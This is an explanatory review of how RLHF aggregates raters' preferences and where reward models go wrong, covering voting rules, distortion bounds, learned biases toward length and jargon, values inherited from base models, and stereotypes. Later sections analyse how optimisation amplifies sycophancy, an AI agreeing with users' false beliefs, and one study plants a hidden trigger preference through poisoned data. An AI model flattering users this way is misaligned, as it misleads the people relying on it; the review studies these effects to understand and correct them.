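An answer's Borda count is its average percentile across raters. A rater's percentile for an answer is the share of all answers that she ranks below it, with ties counting half. Her top answer therefore counts the same whether she finds it life-changing or only slightly better than the rest. The Pell Grant answer loses because its great value to a few students counts for no more than a first-place ranking.

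The two rules agree when the differences between raters behave like random noise of the same kind for every answer. This is plausible when the differences come from slips and passing moods, but much less so when they come from raters' income, politics or whether they favour helpfulness or harmlessness, because these change people's views of some answers far more than others.

### Whether Borda count is a good rule

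B is a reasonable choice in the story example because every rater puts it first or second, whereas 40% put A last. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of voting and mechanism design in machine learning, An and Du (2026) describe Borda count as favouring consensus, without calling it a bad rule. They suggest that it may help explain why some chatbots sound like a "safe average", but they offer no measurement of this. Borda count also limits the influence of extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous to follow.

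The main objection to Borda count is that it can overrule a majority. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote, and many voting theorists think such an option should win whenever one exists. A is the Condorcet winner here, but it loses under Borda count. The result also depends on which other options are on the ballot, as removing C shows. In RLHF, the options are whatever answers the developers' models happened to produce.

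If every rater prefers one answer to another, the first should score higher. This condition, called *Pareto optimality*, seems harder to give up than majority rule. Borda count satisfies it, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also beats each third answer at least as often as the other does. But the guarantee depends on the reward model being free to give any answer any score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out a theorem by Ge and colleagues for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, such as length and politeness. With such rewards, Bradley-Terry fitting can rank two answers in the opposite order to the one every rater chose. In the proof, the two answers are almost identical, so the other comparisons largely determine the weights. A large neural network is less restricted because it can learn its own features, so the theorem applies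 less directly to current reward models than to simple ones.

Raters can also gain by misreporting. If more than a third of the candour group claimed to prefer C, the empty praise, to B, then A would have the highest Borda count. In the data, these false choices would look the same as sincere ones.

An and Du report Dai and Fleisig's caution about applying election theorems to RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of answers, and the answers it produces change as it trains.

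Whether a designer would choose Borda count depends on what she is building. For comments on a story, B may be what she wants. The college company would probably want to give more weight to the needs of poorer students, and neither voting nor averaging is a sensible way to answer a factual question such as what the capital of Australia is. Yet An and Du observe that developers often adopt Borda count unintentionally, as a by-product of a standard loss function.

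### How much satisfaction a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far RLHF can fall short of the best possible average utility. They assume that each user gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and compares answers according to her own Bradley-Terry model:

P(user prefers y to y′) = σ(k × (her utility for y − her utility for y′))

The number k, which Gölz and colleagues write as β, sets how reliably users choose the answer they value more. At k = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. Gölz and colleagues define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the average utility they might have had.

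They prove that if each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

For k = 5, D is about 2.5. The proof describes a small group that loves one answer and a large group that slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the loved answer can't be identified from the data. Strong feelings count for too little because the sigmoid function flattens out, so doubling an already large difference in utility barely changes how often a user chooses the better answer.

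Borda count has a distortion of at most D², which is about 6.4 for k = 5. This guarantee is always worse than D. The same results apply to RLHF when there is no penalty for moving away from the base model. When that movement is limited, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k.

This can happen because the reward model may be accurate about answers the policy rarely gives. Suppose most comparisons involve answer Z, which nearly everyone loves but the base model almost never produces. The scores of X and Y then depend mainly on how often each beats Z. If a tiny minority loves Y, Y may beat Z slightly more often than X does, even though most people prefer X to Y. Training can't raise the share of Z much within the limit, so its main effect is to shift the policy from X to Y, which has the higher score.

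These results describe worst cases constructed by theorists. They show that more data cannot remove the problem, but they do not measure how much satisfaction the users of any real chatbot lose. The exponential result also holds only when the compared answers differ greatly from those the base model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the compared answers match the base model's usual ones.

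### Whose opinions reward models match

Researchers can compare a reward model's scores with what people think. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) tested seven openly available reward models on survey questions. One set, OpinionQA, has 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls, with answers from 60 overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. Another, PRISM, contains people's conversations with language models and the feedback those people gave, and also covers 60 groups.

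Yang had each reward model score each possible answer to a question separately, then converted the scores into percentages. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 67%, 24% and 9%. Yang then measured how closely these percentages matched the share of people who gave each answer, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

On PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the reward model Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia-7B. The choice of reward model affected the match more than the choice of group. Part of this range may reflect how widely the models spread their scores rather than which answers they favour. If the scores in the example were 4, 2 and 0, the first answer's share would rise to 87%, although the order would stay the same.

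The reward models were more consistent in which groups they matched best. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Agreement was highest for income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.80), and much lower for ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05). The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

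Yang also tried to steer the reward models by adding text about a group to the prompt. One version added a short self-description, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third included a survey question about the trait with its answer. The effect sizes were statistically significant but small, at 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064. In most cases the reward models matched a group's opinions better without the added text.

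The study gives good evidence that these reward models fit some groups' views better than others', but it does not identify the cause. The raters may have come mostly from certain groups, the fitting may have favoured some views over others, or the leaning may have come from the base model. Yang collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, used one question format in the main tests, and did not train policies with these reward models to see whether they would show the same pattern.

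### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. One version predicts a mean and a spread, while another assigns a probability to each of ten fixed scores. When raters split over an answer because of hidden context, the best-fitting model gives that answer a wide range, and more data will not narrow it.

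The developer can use the range to find answers with a wide spread (standard deviation) and learn why people disagree about them. She can also train cautiously by using a low point in the range as the reward. Suppose a harmful but useful answer has a mean of 2 and a spread of 1, and a refusal has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.2. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but at the 1st percentile it scores about −0.3 and the refusal about 0.5, so cautious training favours the refusal.

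The researchers tested this with Anthropic's comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. In the original data, a reward model could often predict the criterion from the prompt, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. They then gave each reward model 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

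| Reward model | Criterion in the training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | Both, mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, used cautiously | Both, mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten fixed scores, using the mean | Both, mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
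| Ten fixed scores, used cautiously | Both, mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best cautious version chose the harmful answer in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for a single score, but was 2 percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. The improvement came from the caution, since both new versions chose the harmful answer more often than the ordinary reward model when the researchers used only the means.

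The method also detected the mixing. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers rather than from hidden context. With the mean-and-spread version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the mixture.

These results are encouraging, but the test was small. The relabelling made the hidden context stronger than in the original data, and when GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original raters, it agreed with them only 63% of the time. The researchers scored existing answers and did not train a chatbot. Caution also penalises any answer that divides people, a drawback that jailbreak prompts do not reveal. In the story example, it would count against the blunt criticism, which most raters like best, and could give a small group of objectors almost a veto.

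### Separate reward models

If the developer knows which criterion each rater used, she can train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decide openly how to combine them. The first two rows of the table show why she would need both. The harmlessness model rarely scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one, but it was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test a combination of the two models.

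The same idea works for groups of people. An and Du describe a method called PAL, which learns features that all users share and a separate reward function for each user or group. They report that it can adapt to a new user from a few examples, but they give no figures for its effect on a finished chatbot. Developers using such methods must know or infer which group each rater belongs to, and each group supplies only part of the data. An and Du also note that personalised models may become unstable or let someone manipulate a particular group's model. If everyone is to use the same chatbot, the developer still has to combine the groups' scores by some rule.

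### Choosing the voting rule

Developers could instead choose a voting rule deliberately. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that some alternatives to Borda count need only the share of raters who prefer each answer in each pair, so they require no new data. One is the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat by a majority. In the story example, A beats both rivals, so it comes first.

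An and Du describe smooth loss functions, from their earlier work with a colleague, that approximate two majority-based rules, Copeland and Kemeny. The smoothing is necessary because the Copeland rule treats a 51% majority and a 99% majority alike, so a few mistaken labels can reverse a close contest, and because training algorithms need a loss that changes gradually. A simpler option is to keep the Bradley-Terry loss and change how much each comparison counts. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitable weights can ensure both Pareto optimality and agreement with majorities, at least when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features.

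*Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy that would win at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the allowed distance of the base model. It does not give each answer a single score. If there is a Condorcet winner and no limit on distance, the policy always gives that answer. If majorities form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the policy varies its answers. With three equally large groups in a perfectly balanced cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes the corresponding voting rule for RLHF.

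Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user, regardless of which pairs the raters see or what the base model is. This is a strong theoretical argument for Nash learning, but the proof concerns the worst case and does not show that users would like the resulting chatbot more. In the story example, Nash learning without a distance limit would always give the blunt criticism, the answer that 40% of raters like least.

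## Preferences of the reward model that no rater expressed

Raters' sincere votes can combine into a ranking that none of them holds, even when they have compared all the answers in it. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody compared, and those scores can depend on features the raters never considered. Some of these preferences come from the comparisons, because a feature happened to accompany the answers that raters liked, and others were already in the base model.

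### How an accident in the data becomes a preference

Suppose raters always choose the better-informed answer and don't care about technical vocabulary. Experts use more jargon, so when only one of two answers contains it, that answer is better informed, and raters choose it, 54% of the time. A reward model that could recognise jargon but not knowledge would fit these choices best by scoring answers with jargon higher by log(0.54 / 0.46), or about 0.16. It would give the same bonus to a simple answer needlessly rewritten in technical terms, even though no rater expressed a liking for jargon.

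An early attempt to measure such effects came from Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*. They divide the features of a text into *target features*, which developers want the reward model to learn, and *spoiler features*, which it picks up by accident. They used Anthropic's comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, about 160,800 pairs, and had GPT-4 Turbo label every text for those two targets and 17 other features, such as eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted an equation to the scores of an open reward model:

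reward = baseline for the prompt + sum of the weights of the features present + error

A harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one whose other features were the same, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. In an earlier version of the reward model, which had not been trained on Anthropic's data, the weight on harmlessness was −0.85. Training on that data therefore had the intended effect. It also reduced the weight on eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, but did not remove it.

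In 26% of pairs, the trained reward model still gave the higher score to the answer that the rater had rejected. These disagreements may not all be the reward model's mistakes. Where GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one answer, they matched the rater's choice in 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model agreed with the rater, but in only 34% of those where both disagreed. The raters may have chosen carelessly in the second group, or the two AI systems may apply a similar standard of helpfulness that the raters did not share.

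An equation of this kind can't fully separate features that usually appear together, so Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone with the same meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only positive tone had a clear effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to favouring the other answer rose by 13%.

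### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used rewriting to study five features of answers: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they took 100 questions and made a pair of answers to each.

1. GPT-4o answered the question.
2. A language model rewrote the answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer, with instructions to change nothing else.
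3. The model then rewrote that version to take the feature out again.

The researchers compared only the second and third texts. Both had been rewritten, so any side effects of rewriting should be similar in the two. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models trained on the Skywork collection. This set of comparisons has been used to train many leading open reward models.

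The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%. The reward models preferred the structured answer even more often, 89.5% of the time, but this is less clearly a fault because people liked structure about as often, so the models were mostly predicting them correctly.

The reward models chose the response with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The models did not favour jargon overall, but they did not reproduce people's dislike of it. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49%, so the reward models predicted people's choices about jargon no better than a judge who ignored the content. Disagreement over vagueness was also above 50%, but that result is less independent than the others because three of the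 researchers judged those pairs, which needed expertise.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one of the two answers was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Yet people who saw jargon added to an otherwise similar answer usually rejected it. The most likely explanation is that jargon in the original data came with something else that raters valued. However, the two groups of raters also differed, and jargon is easier to notice when little else changes.

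#### Correcting the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on new comparisons. They took pairs from the training data in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference label. A few hundred to a thousand such pairs for each feature were enough to change the scores. The table shows how this affected the models' disagreement with people.

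| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the first two changes are clearly different from zero. The method puts the chosen feature on the losing side of every new pair, which helps when people dislike the feature. People like structure, so the new pairs for that feature trained the reward models on a false preference. Average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed in any of these cases, so a developer relying on that test would not have noticed the difference.

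Widely used reward models show similar overcorrection. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of about 180, and a correct answer padded to nearly 480. The oldest model did no better than chance when both answers were of ordinary length, but it often picked the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded.

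Fein and colleagues instead propose removing a bias inside the reward model. They average the model's internal state over long answers, subtract the average over short ones, and use the difference as the direction that represents length. They then remove the component along that direction from each answer's internal state before the model scores it. This narrowed the gap between long and short correct answers, and average accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

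Fein and colleagues also found a less obvious bias. All five reward models gave scores that varied with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4. Fein and colleagues think the same simple deletion is unlikely to remove this bias, because familiarity is too entangled with content.

All these tests start from a suspected feature, but *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search that doesn't need one. It generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, filters them by checking altered versions of the answers, and groups the remaining explanations into six candidate biases. For its correction, it adds each bias to rejected answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues do.

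### Leanings inherited from the base model

Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model and replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. The rest of the model starts out unchanged, so if the base model learned from its training text to associate greatness with love rather than freedom, the conversion does not remove that association.

One-word answers make these preferences easy to study, because researchers can score every token in the vocabulary and find the highest- and lowest-scoring answers exactly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) introduced the technique and found sharp differences between ten reward models, even some from the same developer. When the prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. One built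 on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured that difference using word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, and *communion* words, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. Ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

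Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models were not simply giving certain words high scores whatever the question. The effect sizes (the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread) were between 0.40 and 0.43, which means the two groups overlap heavily. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 61% or 62% of the time.

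The difference also appears among the ten highest-scoring tokens. For the Gemma-based models, an average of five were communion words and none were agency words. For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were communion words and 2.3 were agency words.

#### Tracing the difference to the language models

The language models themselves showed the same split, both before and after instruction tuning. Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words as answers to the positive questions, and Gemma to communion words.

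Christian and colleagues also compared the language models by running RLHF's formula for the trained policy backwards, to find the reward that would turn language model 1 into language model 2:

reward of y = (1/β) × log(probability under model 2 / probability under model 1) + a constant

On its own, this ratio overweights tokens that both models would almost never write. A token with a probability of one in a billion under the first model and one in a trillion under the second gets a large negative score, although nobody would notice the difference. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. A word that the first model gives 60% of the time and the second 20% then scores 0.4 × log(0.2 / 0.6), or −0.44, while the one-in-a-billion token scores practically zero.

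In the comparison from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, "Freedom" ranked first among some 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison with 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every one.

#### How many comparisons it takes to remove

Differences between published reward models could still come from their training. To rule this out, Christian and colleagues trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings, and scored the full vocabulary at intervals during training. On Skywork's 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant.

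They also varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, using a second collection. More data reduced the gap, and closing most of it took around 100,000 comparisons or more in these experiments. The choice of collection made little difference.

That number is not a general threshold. A third base model, Qwen, leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons. Reward models from another group still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that group used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and the method may also preserve the base model's leanings. The controlled experiments used models with two or three billion weights and measured only agency and communion.

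Christian and colleagues do not explain how the leaning survives. One plausible reason is that comparisons of chatbot answers rarely depend on whether love matters more than freedom. The fitting loss then puts little pressure on the reward model to change its scores on that question, just as a robot cannot learn about lava by training in an environment without it.

### Opposite biases that cancel in the average

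*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) examines preferences with more obvious social consequences. One of its tests, StereoSet, has 2,123 pairs of sentences that continue a short context. In each pair, one sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The paper reports results as log-odds, and the table converts those for Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, into percentages.

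| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotypical continuation preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The reward model favours stereotypes about gender and occupation and disfavours those about race and religion, although its overall figure of 51% is close to neutral. There are so few religion pairs that their confidence interval includes 50%. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 showed a statistically significant preference for gender stereotypes and 12 for occupational ones, and none significantly preferred the reverse on either. On race, seven favoured stereotypes and seven disfavoured them.

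The choice of test for a bias can also mislead a developer. WinoGender compares sentences that differ only in a pronoun or other gendered word. The reward model ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between the male and female versions. But on StereoSet it chose the gender stereotype in about two thirds of pairs, the highest rate among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. The two tests measure different things, and a model can score "he" and "she" equally on average while still preferring "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers.

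Reward models ranked higher on RewardBench avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but this relationship disappeared within families of models that share a base. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that the base-model family predicts this better than rank does. That fits the findings on inherited values, but models in one family often also share training data and methods, which Christian and colleagues held constant and this study did not.

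The scores also depend on how the prompt states the task. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, which seemed to show a strong tendency to avoid stereotypes. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, the model strongly preferred the coherent sentence, and its overall tendency to avoid stereotypes reversed.

### Whether an inherited leaning is an error

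The reward models' tolerance of jargon began as an aggregate pressure, since raters could defend their individual choices and the pressure came only from the combined effect of those choices. But when a reward model scores a needlessly technical answer above a plain one that raters would prefer, that score is an error, because the developer wanted the model to predict the raters' choices.

No rewards produced an inherited leaning, so it can't be an aggregate pressure when the reward model starts training. Whether it is an error depends on how the raters would rank the words, and Christian and colleagues did not ask people to rank them. Their controlled experiment still supports the limited conclusion that if two reward models trained on the same comparisons put "Love" and "Freedom" in opposite orders, at most one of them can be predicting those raters correctly. If the raters are evenly divided,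 the two words should score the same, and both models are wrong.

This leaning has a cumulative effect when the reward model's scores are used to train a policy. The reward model might score each answer that appeals to relationships slightly higher than the raters would have, and over many updates the policy would move towards such answers. Checking the raters' labels would reveal no errors to correct. A developer could instead collect comparisons on the neglected question, or train a second reward model from a different base model and look for answers on which the two models' scores disagree.

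Christian and colleagues regard the choice of base model as a choice of values as well as performance. If a developer picked Gemma because of the difference, the resulting score would be an intended judgement, but the same score would be an accident if they picked Gemma for its speed. The standard for gender stereotypes comes from the StereoSet labels and was never stated by the raters, but few developers would defend rewarding the stereotype if someone showed them that their reward model did so.

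### What a policy might learn from these scores

Most of these tests measure how often a reward model prefers one answer, but not by how much. A reward model that gave every structured answer an extra 0.01 would prefer structure in 100% of otherwise equal pairs. With β = 1, that bonus would raise a policy's share of structured answers only from 30% to 30.2%. The effect also depends on what the policy writes, since a high score for a one-word answer has no influence on a policy that never gives one.

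Base-model leanings may have more effect than the reward model's scores suggest, because both the policy and the reward model can inherit them. Suppose both start from a language model that produces "Love" twice as often as "Freedom", and the reward model scores "Love" 0.5 higher. If the penalty for moving away from the base model has weight β = 1, the trained policy's odds of producing "Love" rather than "Freedom" become 2 × e^0.5, or about 3.3 to 1. The penalty preserves the policy's inherited leaning and does not correct the reward model's.

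Neither Fein and colleagues nor Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined what policies learn from the biases they measured. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, followed a planted preference through both stages of training to find out whether a company had trained on private documents. They altered 1% of the data so that the reward model would favour an odd pattern, such as a string of emojis, whenever a document contained a rare marker. The preference was much weaker in the policy. By measuring how much the marker raised the probability of the pattern, they identified 67% of the policies trained on the documents, while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. However, a policy has few chances to earn extra reward from a rare marker, whereas it can use jargon or add length in almost every answer.

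In a more direct experiment, *BiasReducer* (2026) trains two policies with the same starting model, prompts, penalty and training schedule, but corrects the reward model for only one of them. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then rates the answers for quality and checks them for needless length, unsupported confidence and sycophancy. This design isolates the effect of the reward, but an AI evaluator can have unstated preferences too, so human judgements of the same answers would strengthen the comparison.

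## How optimisation enlarges a small bias in the reward

Training can greatly amplify a bias in the reward, as it does with sycophancy. Even if raters favour agreement only slightly and the reward model predicts their choices accurately, the trained policy can agree with users' mistakes far more often than one would expect from the raters' votes. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens, starting from the formula for the policy that RLHF aims at.

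### When training increases a behaviour

Suppose a user states a false belief in a prompt. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it, so the average of A is the share of answers that agree. Training gives an answer with reward r the weight w = e^(β × r). All averages below are over answers from the base model.

Training multiplies each answer's probability by w, then divides by the average of w so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The share of agreeing answers after training is therefore

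average of (A × w) / average of w

Subtracting the share before training gives

change in share = [average of (A × w) − average of A × average of w] / average of w

The expression in square brackets is the *covariance* of A and w, which is positive if agreeing answers have higher weights on average than the rest. Because w is always positive, the sign of the covariance alone determines whether training increases or decreases agreement. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when the base model's agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(β × r) than its other answers. The same proof applies to any other feature, such as whether an answer contains jargon.

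When A can only be 0 or 1, the result takes a simpler form:

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (w₁ − w₀) / average of w

Here p is the share of agreeing answers before training, w₁ is their average weight, and w₀ is the average weight of the correcting answers. If the base model never agrees with a false belief, p is 0 and the change is 0 whatever the rewards are. A base model that rarely agrees with false beliefs therefore has some protection against a biased reward.

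#### A gap of half a point

Suppose the base model agrees with the user 30% of the time and corrects them 70% of the time. Agreeing answers earn a reward of 1.0 and correcting ones earn 0.5. At β = 2, the weights are e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72, and their average under the base model is 4.12. Agreement rises by 0.21 × 4.67 / 4.12 = 0.24, from 30% to 54%.

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Agreeing answers | Average reward |
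|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 30% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 41% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 54% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 76% | 0.88 |
| 8 | 96% | 0.98 |

A developer who watched only the average reward would see steady improvement.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. If the base model had given both kinds of answer equally often, training at β = 1 would have produced agreement 62% of the time, the same as the raters. Higher pressure makes the policy more one-sided than the raters. At β = 4, it would have produced agreement 88% of the time.

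#### When the average reward misleads

With very little pressure, the share changes by approximately β × p × (1 − p) × the gap between the two groups' average rewards. In the example, β = 0.1 raises the share by about one percentage point. A developer can therefore predict the start of the drift by comparing average rewards.

Stronger pressure gives more influence to the highest rewards, which can favour a different behaviour from the average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example in which a few corrections earn very high rewards. The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose every correction earns 1, while one agreeing answer in ten earns 5 and the rest earn 0, so agreeing answers average only 0.5. At β = 0.2, agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. At β = 1 it rises to 71%, because a reward of 5 has a weight of 148 and a reward of 1 has a weight of 2.7. A developer who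 tested the reward model by comparing averages would have expected agreement to fall.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also apply pressure without changing the policy's weights. In *best-of-N* selection, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest, so the pressure increases with N.

Let U be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer wins if the other N − 1 answers all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1). Shapira and colleagues show that

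change in share = N × covariance of A and U^(N−1)

Like training, best-of-N increases agreement if agreeing answers are more common among those with the highest scores, but it uses only the order of the scores. Suppose all agreeing answers score 0.01 higher than all correcting ones, and the base model agrees 30% of the time. Training at β = 4 would raise agreement only to 31%. With best-of-N, the user receives a correction only if all N answers are corrections, so agreement rises to 76% (1 − 0.7⁴) with four answers and to more than 99% with sixteen. Real scores vary a good deal within each group, so a gap this small would seldom decide which answer is chosen, but best-of-N can still turn a small, consistent advantage into a large effect.

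### From comparisons to a biased reward

In RLHF the reward gap comes from raters' comparisons. The informative ones are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues summarise them in a single number, the comparison bias:

B = average over mixed pairs of log(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the data are unlimited, the gap in average reward is exactly B.

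Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward, which makes B negative. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time. The tenth endorses something dangerous, and raters choose it only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed comparisons. The first nine each have log-odds of 0.41 and the tenth has log-odds of −4.60, so B, the average, is about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even if agreement wins almost every comparison, provided raters favour the correction strongly enough in the rare cases where agreement loses.

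A negative B is little comfort to a developer, because it predicts only the effect of the first small step of optimisation. If all the corrections in this example have the same score, agreement starts to rise once β exceeds about 0.1, and at β = 1 it has gone from 30% to 37%. Training removes the dangerous answers and moves much of their probability to the mildly sycophantic ones, which raters like slightly better than corrections.

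The link between B and the reward gap also loosens when one score per answer cannot reproduce the raters' choices, as in the example of the short story. Shapira and colleagues bound the discrepancy:

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. With win rates between 10% and 90% and an average error of 2 percentage points, the gap could fall short of B by as much as 0.22. A modest bias in the comparisons might then disappear or change sign in the reward model.

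#### What real comparisons favour

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for this bias in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features and fitted an equation to the raters' choices. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion weights. Other things being equal, an answer was somewhat more likely to win if it matched the user's beliefs. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, so the two features compete whenever the user is mistaken.

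More recent work finds the bias less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded answers in three collections of comparisons, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Counting every preferred answer that agrees with the user would therefore overstate the problem, since some of those users are right.

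### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues used SycophancyEval to measure how often reward models favour agreement with a mistake. It is a collection of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes.

For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user's stance and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. The researchers scored them with open reward models of three designs, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion weights.

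On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer, and the larger reward models did no better than the small one. On most prompts, the reward models favoured the correction. Whether training increases sycophancy overall depends on the size of the score gaps as well as their number.

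The instructions may have changed more than how much the answers agreed with the user. An answer written to support the user may also sound warmer or more confident, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the measured gap could therefore reflect a preference for style. The prompts are also uneven, and one is about the model's favourite colour, which the user cannot be wrong about.

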